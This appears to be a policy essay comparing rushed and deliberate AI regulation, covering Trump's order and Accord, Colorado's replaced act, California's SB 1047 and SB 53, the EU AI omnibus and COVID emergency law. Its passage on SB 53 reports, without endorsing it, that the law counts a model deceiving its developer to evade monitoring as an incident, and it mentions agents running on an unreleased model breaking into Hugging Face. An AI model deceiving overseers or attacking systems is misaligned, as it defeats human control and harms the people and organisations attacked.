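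In the second case, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that turn a real person's picture into a sexual image. xAI had sued three days before the ban took effect, claiming that it violated free speech. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. He wrote that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that all but one member of the state legislature had supported the ban.

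The vote helped Minnesota in court, because a judge deciding whether to suspend a law weighs the public interest, and near-unanimous votes are good evidence of what the public wants. But the decision was preliminary, and Frank also faulted xAI for waiting three months to sue. A ban on fake pornography is also about the easiest kind of AI law to defend, so a state with a closely contested law on frontier models could not expect to fare as well in court.

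### Money and the meaning of deception

Trump's order also put federal money at stake. Congress had created a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband, and about half the money was left over after the administration cut the cost of building networks. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws their share of the money meant for purposes other than construction, as far as federal law allowed. A Commerce official said in March that this would affect "a handful of states", according to *Roth* (2026) in Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats called it an unlawful refusal to spend money that Congress had approved.

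Every state then had to wait, including those with no AI law. Officials said in March that they needed more time to decide which uses to permit and which states were ineligible. In early September, six months after Trump's deadline, they opened unused money to applications for locations that earlier rounds had missed, Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports. But further guidance on the non-construction money was not coming soon, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

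Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the FTC Act's ban on deceiving consumers could override state AI laws. The FTC argues that AI companies lead people to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give, so a company misleads its users if a state makes it alter accurate answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. Because the company could not obey both the state law and the FTC Act, the agency concludes that the federal law prevails.

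Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear, and the FTC Act's ban on deception is very general. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, concludes that judges are unlikely to accept that the ban overrides state AI laws, and that the commission would need to issue a formal rule. He also denies that any state law then in effect required models to mislead people. A company could in any case avoid the supposed conflict between state and federal law by telling users how it adjusts its answers, since disclosed adjustments are hard to call deceptive.

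The commission's two members approved the proposal on 1 July and took public comments until the end of the month. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* explains that even a final version would not bind anyone by itself. Moriarty thinks the commission barely argued for preemption and mostly set out an aggressive theory of its own power to regulate AI models, even though the order was meant to reduce regulation.

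Nearly a year after Trump signed the order, no court had accepted its preemption theory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as saying that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. But the administration could still influence states without winning in court. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill died after a White House letter that had no legal force. Fiefia still went on to beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast.

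Trump's order is too recent to compare fairly with Biden's on durability. Trump is still in office, and the first successor who could revoke the order takes over in January 2029. Revoking it would end the task force and the funding condition, but would not revive a state bill that legislators had dropped in the meantime.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump tried a third way of acting without Congress, asking the companies to agree. He and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the arrangement.

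No statute or order backs these promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under very different standards.

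Biden also began with voluntary commitments, in 2023. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the Accord with those commitments and notes that models are now far more powerful. Biden added a reporting duty about three months after the first round of commitments. Trump, by contrast, first set up government reviews of new models in his order of 2 June 2026, then left the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire under the Accord.

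On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They are to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. They will therefore consult the public after the companies have agreed on their commitments with the president.

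The first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for their board committees to meet by then. This is faster than Congress, and faster than Biden's officials managed with quarterly reporting. It is also easier, because each company can decide for itself what is enough.

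The Accord may have some legal effect. A company that publicly promises independent audits and then skips them could be misleading its customers, and the FTC can act against deception without a new law. But Ferguson's commission would have to choose to bring the case, and it would have no broken promise to punish if a company had openly withdrawn from the Accord or never signed it.

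## Colorado's replaced AI law and California's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later without enforcing it, though a statute would normally be expected to outlast an executive order like Biden's. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later.

### A law passed in four weeks

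Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on 10 April 2024, drawing on a Connecticut bill. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the Senate passed Rodriguez's bill by 23 votes to 11 on 3 May and the House passed it by 41 to 22 on 8 May. The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day, twenty-eight days after the bill was introduced. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that Colorado lawmakers approved the bill on the last day of their session, a day after a veto threat had in effect killed the Connecticut bill.

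The act covered "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and schooling. Developers, who build these systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, intended or not. The law would have presumed that a deployer had taken such care if it ran a risk-management programme, assessed the system's effects, reviewed the system every year and told people about its role in decisions. To qualify, it also had to let people correct their data and, where feasible, appeal to a human.

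Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May but sent lawmakers a letter of reservations, worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left time for changes. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, told him that the lawmaking had been "rushed" and that companies had hardly been able to test the bill. Consumer advocates also had complaints. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the enforcement provisions very weak, but he thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

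Colorado's legislators passed this statute quickly, spending less time on the whole bill than Biden's officials spent negotiating with AI companies before he signed his order. The process slowed down after the Colorado bill was signed.

### Two years of renegotiation

In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise the act. They wanted to narrow its definition of AI and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and an attempt to postpone the act also failed. Polis then put the act on the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap.

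Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counts four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists at that session. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports that negotiators had a tentative deal on Sunday 24 August, but it collapsed the next morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their systems discriminate. Rodriguez said that business groups, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together, but the big technology companies had refused because of the liability. He removed everything from his bill except a new start date, 30 June 2026. The House approved it by 48 votes to 14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

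Business Law Today denies that this was a victory for the industry, because the act was still standing. This is a fair point about bargaining, since the strict version would take effect if the two sides never agreed, which gave companies a reason to offer consumer groups something. But the threat became less believable once legislators had moved the effective date.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the act would force it to change the answers of Grok, its chatbot, to suit the state's view of fairness, which would violate its right to free speech. It also objected that the act reached any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever a company had built it, National Law Review reports. The Justice Department joined two weeks later. Its complaint, as CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* summarises it, was that companies had to guard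 against unintended discrimination while the act permitted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

xAI also used the words of the state's own leaders. Its complaint quoted Polis's signing letter and similar concerns from five other prominent Colorado Democrats, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). One of the five was Weiser, the official xAI was suing. By signing a law he publicly doubted, Polis had given its opponents evidence against it.

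The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, moved through the legislature even faster than the original. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists its introduction on 1 May, its passage on 9 May and Polis's signature on 14 May. Those eight days in the legislature are a poor measure of the thought that went into the bill, because a task force Polis convened spent six months on the framework behind it, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. CBS News (2026) reports that this time the bill had broad support from both parties. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

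Most of the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old one was due to start. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old law in the meantime. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) instead describes a federal court order of 27 April that temporarily blocked enforcement. On either account, no company faced a penalty under the 2024 act.

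### What Colorado removed

The largest loss is the duty of reasonable care, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement also removed the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and yearly reviews, along with the duty to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, but businesses no longer have to check their systems for it.

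People who are denied a job or a loan keep several rights under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A business must tell them beforehand that it uses automated technology, explain the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and let them correct wrong data. It must also offer a review by a trained person with the power to overrule the system, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act required human review where technically feasible, so a company can now cite cost as a reason not to offer it.

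The new act also settles the dispute that caused the August talks to fail. If a system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts assign the developer and the deployer each their share of the fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. Neither side can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. This rule is more careful than the 2024 act's and is probably the best result of the two years.

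Enforcement will be light. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to fix a correctable violation before suing. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

Colorado is better evidence than Biden's order that haste shortens a measure's life, because the same governor and sponsor were behind both the act and its replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to two later pressures, the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay its own. Those may explain how much Colorado gave up, but not why it reopened the law, because Polis and Rodriguez had promised, within a month of the signing, to change it.

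The long wait before the act's start date also did damage. Companies could already see what compliance would cost them, but no applicant had yet used the act to challenge a rejection, so the people it was meant to help would not notice losing it.

The replacement may also be delayed or blocked. Weiser's department held a hearing on the detailed rules on 26 October, and its drafts drew hundreds of comments, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that no duty apply until twelve months after the final rules. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) warns that although the new law ended the argument over the 2024 act, xAI's lawsuit was still pending in October and could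 block the replacement too.

### California's first bill and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, took longer over his bill. According to Bustamante, he introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the final votes came in late August, nearly seven months later. On 15 August, after advice from the industry, Wiener made substantial changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

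SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes rather than loans and job applications. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples of the "critical harms" it aimed to prevent. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

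Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Large models would face strict rules even for trivial tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

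### The working group and SB 53

To get that evidence, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. They took no position on any bill, but recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, outside experts check those claims, the law protect employees who raise concerns, and the state collect reports of incidents.

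This process improved throughput legitimacy more than input legitimacy. Anyone could read the reasoning and object to it, but the governor had picked the leaders, and three weeks of written comments allowed only limited public participation.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added rules on transparency and incident reporting that followed the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

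| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies covered | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Models that took more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm; penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat violations | No duty of care; fines of up to $1 million for each failure to publish, report or follow the company's own safety framework |
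| Shutdown capability | Developers must be able to shut down every copy they control | None |
| Audits | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | None; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Transparency | Published safety protocol, with redactions | Published safety framework, plus a report with each new model |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
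| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protection only for employees who work on safety risks |

The change in liability matters most. Under SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model it directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court would have decided whether the developer had been careful enough. Under SB 53, the state mostly checks whether a developer kept its own commitments, so a company with a modest safety framework is held to a lower standard than one with an ambitious framework.

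SB 53's narrower definition of an incident matters more than its longer reporting deadline. The law covers incidents that involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so only the deception category could apply, and lawyers could dispute every part of it. SB 1047 would also have counted any case in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The attack would have fitted that description more easily.

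SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few ways. A large developer must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including models it has not released. SB 1047 had no such requirement, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on an unreleased model. The state's technology department must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, which partly addresses Newsom's worry about locking in rules for a young technology.

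### Better deliberation or smaller demands

On the sceptical view, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill because it demanded less of the companies, and the year of expert study had little to do with it. Good evidence supports this view. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was its focus on the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties. Legislators had passed the first bill by wide margins, so they didn't need persuading either.

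The dropped provisions were also the most burdensome. The experts had favoured outside checks, and a draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the result, and Meta and OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, spoke well of SB 53 after Newsom signed it. Newsom had also shown that he would sign narrower AI bills without a year of study. In his veto message, he mentioned more than a dozen that he had approved in the previous thirty days.

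Defenders of the process can reply that the experts gave reasons for some of these choices. They judged computing power the most practical measure of a model's scale for now, preferably combined with other measures, and SB 53 combines it with revenue. They also argued for transparency as a way to produce the evidence needed for stricter rules. On this view, careful deliberation should lead to a modest first law when so much is unknown. The report may also have helped Newsom politically by letting him sign a frontier AI law without seeming to reverse himself.

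The sceptics are probably right about why Newsom signed. He probably would not have accepted SB 1047's liability rules in 2025 just because a panel had studied them. But the working group seems to have influenced which lighter duties went into the bill, because Wiener added the main ones only after its report. If Newsom would have signed the text of SB 53 in 2024, the year of study was largely wasted, but nobody can know whether he would have.

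The year without rules did little harm because no catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 described happened in 2025, though nobody could have counted on that. The weaker duties have been a greater loss. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, companies would have been complying with a kill-switch requirement for over a year and a half by September 2026, when he asked state agencies to propose one.

In exchange, California got a law that companies have to follow. Other legislators may also have copied parts of it. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act uses the same revenue figure and reporting deadline, and the draft that Anthropic offered Congress has the same thresholds for casualties and damage. Neither of the Justice Department's first two cases against state AI laws concerned SB 53. Even so, it is too early to call the statute more durable than an executive order, because Biden's order lasted almost fifteen months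 and SB 53 will not have been in force that long until late March 2027.

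## The European Union's fast-tracked delay of its AI Act

Governments can cite urgency to loosen AI rules as well as to tighten them. In November 2025, three months after Colorado's legislators postponed their AI act, the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed postponing the main duties in the EU's AI Act. The Act had taken more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force on 1 August 2024. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the Commission's draft covered only AI systems built for specific purposes, so negotiators were still arguing about frontier models in the final weeks of negotiations.

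The Commission proposed the amending law, known as the AI omnibus, on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a bill that changes several laws at once. The law entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties it postponed would have applied.

### What the omnibus postponed

The AI Act's most important duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. Developers must manage each system's risks, meet data quality requirements, and check that the system complies before they sell it.

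| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed fields such as biometrics, hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
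| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | New rule | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus did not change the start dates of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The delay therefore matters most to people assessed by high-risk systems, such as job applicants and students.

For some products, the delay could become a permanent exemption. Under the omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later start date extends it to products released during the sixteen-month delay. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 may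 never have to meet the rules, whereas the old timetable would have required it to comply from the start.

Legislators wrote in the law's preamble that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. They concluded that starting on time would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified. The Commission was partly responsible because it had missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. Arba Kokalari, who helped lead the work on the bill in Parliament, said companies needed to know whether their systems were high-risk.

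The European Commission also had a broader aim. It began the memorandum explaining its proposal with its programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden.

### The steps the EU shortened

The omnibus went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, with votes in Parliament and in the Council of member state governments, so it had much the same input legitimacy as the AI Act. The Commission took the largest shortcuts earlier, while preparing its proposal.

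Under its own "Better Regulation" rules, the Commission should assess the likely effects of an important proposal, compare alternatives, and hold a public consultation of at least twelve weeks. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argues that the AI omnibus and a companion bill on data rules should have had proper assessments and consultations before the Commission proposed them. The AI omnibus was already in final negotiations when the paper appeared, and the think tank thought it was too late to assess it.

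The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) came with a staff working document containing the supporting analysis, in place of a full assessment. A presentation published by the Council of the EU lists a call for evidence and a panel of small and medium-sized businesses among the consultations. A call for evidence invites comments early, when the public knows little about what the Commission intends to propose.

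Parliament's committees had four months for their work. The two lead committees adopted their report on 18 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Eight days later the full Parliament approved its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

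Some outside advice came too late to be of much use. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, gave its opinion on the day the parliamentary committees adopted their report, and the Committee of the Regions gave its own on the day of the deal.

EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, but legislators cut this to three "as a matter of urgency". The official text appeared on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes as "at the very last minute". With the normal wait, the omnibus would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk duties were due to apply.

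Parliament still had time to change the bill. InfoCom reports that members added fixed dates. They also backed the ban on "nudifier" apps, after an outcry over people using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make images of undressed women and minors.

### The Ombudsman's three cases

Six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, criticised how the Commission had prepared earlier urgent proposals. Her office investigates complaints about EU institutions, and its recommendations are not binding. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) covers three cases in which the Commission had skipped impact assessments, but does not examine the AI omnibus.

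One case concerned a different omnibus, proposed in February 2025, that would relax companies' duties to look for human rights and environmental abuses in their supply chains. The Commission called competitiveness a matter of "critical urgency", but elsewhere it described simplifying such laws as a "priority". Anjinho pointed out that urgency and priority are not the same thing. The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, instead of the usual minimum of ten working days. The Commission had no record of why it was moving so quickly.

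Another case involved two proposals from November 2023 against migrant smuggling. The Commission defended the first by saying that an urgent need to strengthen Europol, the EU's police agency, left it with little or no choice, but it did not explain why urgency would limit its options. For the second, it gave no reason in the section on impact assessment. Neither proposal had become law when Anjinho reported two years later.

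The third case was a March 2024 proposal to relax environmental rules for farmers, made in response to protests, some of which had turned violent. The Commission could at least point to a sudden event, and the proposal became law within two months. But the Commission had consulted only the four main farming organisations, and it published the supporting evidence more than nine months after making the proposal, when the law was seven months old.

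Anjinho concluded that these failings together amounted to maladministration. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, explain each exemption from its rules when it publishes a proposal, and record who asked for the exemption, who granted it and why. She also asked for a procedure that would keep urgent lawmaking open and based on evidence.

The Commission maintained that all three cases had been urgent. In February 2026 it agreed to consider clearer criteria and to record and explain its exemptions. In April it set out four criteria: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting at once, legal deadlines, and "political context creating a need for urgent action".

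The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases on 23 June, a week after Parliament's final vote on the AI omnibus. Anjinho welcomed the promises but found that they lacked detail. She thought "political context" was too vague because it could let the Commission treat any political priority as urgent. The new record-keeping also seemed to cover only requests from the departments that draft proposals, but in her three cases the instruction to hurry had come from the top of the Commission. The Commission still allowed itself three months to publish its evidence, although the farming bill had become law in two months.

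### Was the AI omnibus urgent?

Anjinho's findings suggest a test for claims of urgency. Officials should be able to say what harm will follow, and by when, if they do not act. They should skip only the steps they do not have time for. They should publish their reasons and evidence while legislators can still use them, and consult as widely as the deadline permits. They should also reserve the fast procedure for the parts of a proposal that cannot wait.

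The postponement of the high-risk duties easily meets the first requirement. On 2 August 2026 companies would have come under binding duties without the standards they needed to comply, and only another law could change that date. Competitiveness alone would not have been enough, because a government could use that argument to hurry almost any bill.

The Commission has a weaker case for skipping the full assessment and consultation. By 19 November 2025, it had only eight and a half months left before the August 2026 deadline, and Parliament and the Council needed nearly all of that time. But legislators had set that deadline in 2024. If officials knew by the spring of 2025 that the standards would be late, they could have consulted the public over the summer.

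Even after November, the Commission had time to consult the public on the AI changes during the negotiations. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission launched a consultation on its digital rules in general alongside the proposals, open until 11 March 2026. That gave people sixteen weeks to comment on the whole rulebook, longer than the minimum for a full consultation on the AI changes alone.

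The AI omnibus compares well with the farming bill on evidence because the Commission published its supporting analysis with the proposal. Legislators had that analysis before they voted, though critics can dispute its quality.

The omnibus does worst on scope, because many of its changes had little to do with the August deadline. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and must only support their learning, though the original duty had been in force since February 2025. Makers of machinery will follow separate rules instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where other product laws protect people well enough for it to relax the Act's requirements. Parliament or the Council can block such a decision within three months. Verfassungsblog's 2023 essay recommended giving the Commission more power of this kind so that the law could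 keep up with AI, with some loss of democratic legitimacy, but the omnibus uses that power to reduce duties.

Adding these changes also put the deadline at risk, because negotiators struggled to agree on machinery. The EU could have passed the new dates on their own, as it did in spring 2025, when it took less than two months to pass a separate law postponing its sustainability rules.

The Commission has a reasonable answer, which it gave in the supply-chain case. Companies preparing for a new deadline want to know what the rules will be, and changing the dates and rules separately can prolong the uncertainty. This is a good reason to settle the high-risk requirements soon, but it doesn't explain why the rewritten staff-training duty had to pass by August.

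The extra changes may not have achieved much either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act as overregulation, yet calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gained more time. If she is right, the EU gave up some scrutiny for simplifications that did not satisfy even people who wanted a lighter law.

### Governing by emergency

In his book on emergency government in the EU, the political theorist Jonathan White argues that leaders now routinely appeal to extreme circumstances that "give licence for unconventional measures of last resort". Zielonka quotes this passage to support his own complaint about rushed government.

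The Ombudsman's cases fit White's argument well. Farm protests, migrant smuggling and slow economic growth are different problems, but the Commission used each as a reason to skip the same steps. Anjinho feared that urgent lawmaking could become routine in the EU.

The AI omnibus fits less well because legislators did not claim that Europe faced an extreme danger, and they kept to the ordinary procedure. They also had a fixed legal deadline, which is a much firmer constraint than a leader's sense of crisis. If they had done nothing, the duties would have taken effect, in some countries before there was an authority to enforce them.

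The EU created this emergency itself, as White's defenders could point out. It chose the date, and then the Commission, the standards bodies and the member states failed to prepare for it. But that did not make it any easier for companies to comply. The EU's responsibility is a better argument for keeping the remedy narrow than for refusing to postpone the duties.

Zielonka doubts that democracies can resist the pressure to move faster, and wants them to find quicker ways for people to take part, including online. He would also give trade unions, cities and civil society groups a role in decisions. The Commission could try this before the next deadline, 2 December 2027. Legislators told it to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but if these are late again, it could again cite a real legal deadline. A public progress check in early 2027 would leave time for a full consultation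 on any further delay.

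## COVID-19 emergency measures and public trust

The European Union postponed its AI duties to meet a deadline its own legislators had set. Governments in March 2020 could not choose their timetable, because COVID-19 infections were multiplying every few days. Their emergency measures are a useful comparison for urgent AI rules, since researchers have studied how those measures affected public trust and how much harm delay caused. Britain and Switzerland both acted first and sought approval afterwards, Britain from Parliament and Switzerland eventually from voters.

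### Britain's lockdowns and the Coronavirus Act

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) counts three sitting days of debate, while the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* counts four. PoliticsHome reports that neither House voted on the bill and that members then left early for a recess of about four weeks.

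Ministers could move this fast partly because officials had drafted legislation after a 2016 exercise that simulated a flu outbreak. They had not consulted Parliament about the draft. The Lords committee recommends consulting Parliament on any future emergency bill, so that legislators can examine the powers before they are needed.

Most of the Act's provisions had a two-year sunset clause. Some MPs thought this was too long, so the government agreed to let the Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions. These votes gave MPs little control, as Fowler (2021) describes in *Coronavirus Act renewal*. The rules allowed ninety minutes for a renewal debate, and the Speaker selected no amendments, so MPs had to keep all the remaining temporary provisions or none. A Commons committee later criticised these "take it or leave it" votes, according to Local Government Lawyer's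 *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*.

A bigger problem was that the lockdowns did not depend on the Coronavirus Act. Ministers imposed them in England under a 1984 public health law, which had no sunset clause and no six-monthly vote. Fowler points out that none of the most intrusive COVID rules came from the Act. If MPs had voted the Act down, ministers could still have ordered people to stay at home.

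Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown on 23 March, and the regulations took effect on 26 March. The UK Parliament's *Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020 Reading list* shows that the Commons debated them on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect, and the Lords on 12 May.

Ministers put 582 coronavirus-related instruments before Parliament by March 2022, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* (2022). Only 27 used the Coronavirus Act. A hundred used the urgent procedure in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which lets a rule take effect as soon as a minister signs it, but the rule lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period. Of the 582 instruments, 66 took effect before Parliament received them.

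Haste also produced mistakes. On 30 October 2020 the government had to correct regulations it had made earlier the same day. It also amended its rules on international travel more than fifty times before replacing them. The requirement for later approval did have some force, though. One set of self-isolation rules lapsed because officials failed to schedule a vote on it in time.

The Lords committee was also concerned that ministers often announced new rules at press conferences before Parliament had seen them, and sometimes described the rules wrongly. The committee linked the resulting confusion to wrongful criminal charges and thought it might have weakened public compliance.

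Ministers had another option, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which permits very broad emergency regulations but ends them after seven days unless both Houses approve. Even approved regulations lapse after thirty days, and Parliament can amend them. The government said that this law was for sudden events and that using it for a pandemic would have invited legal challenges. This argument had some merit, because the Act is unavailable when existing legislation would do the job without serious delay. But a Commons committee concluded that the Act could have served as a stop-gap while MPs examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. Ministers could also have promised votes on the same timetable whichever law they used.

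### Three referendums in Switzerland

The Swiss government, a seven-member Federal Council, also began with emergency decrees. Its guide for voters, *COVID-19 Act* (2021), explains that the council relied on the constitution because existing epidemic law did not cover every measure the country needed. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Home Affairs' *Loi COVID-19* (2021), such decrees last six months, and the government must send Parliament a bill to keep them longer.

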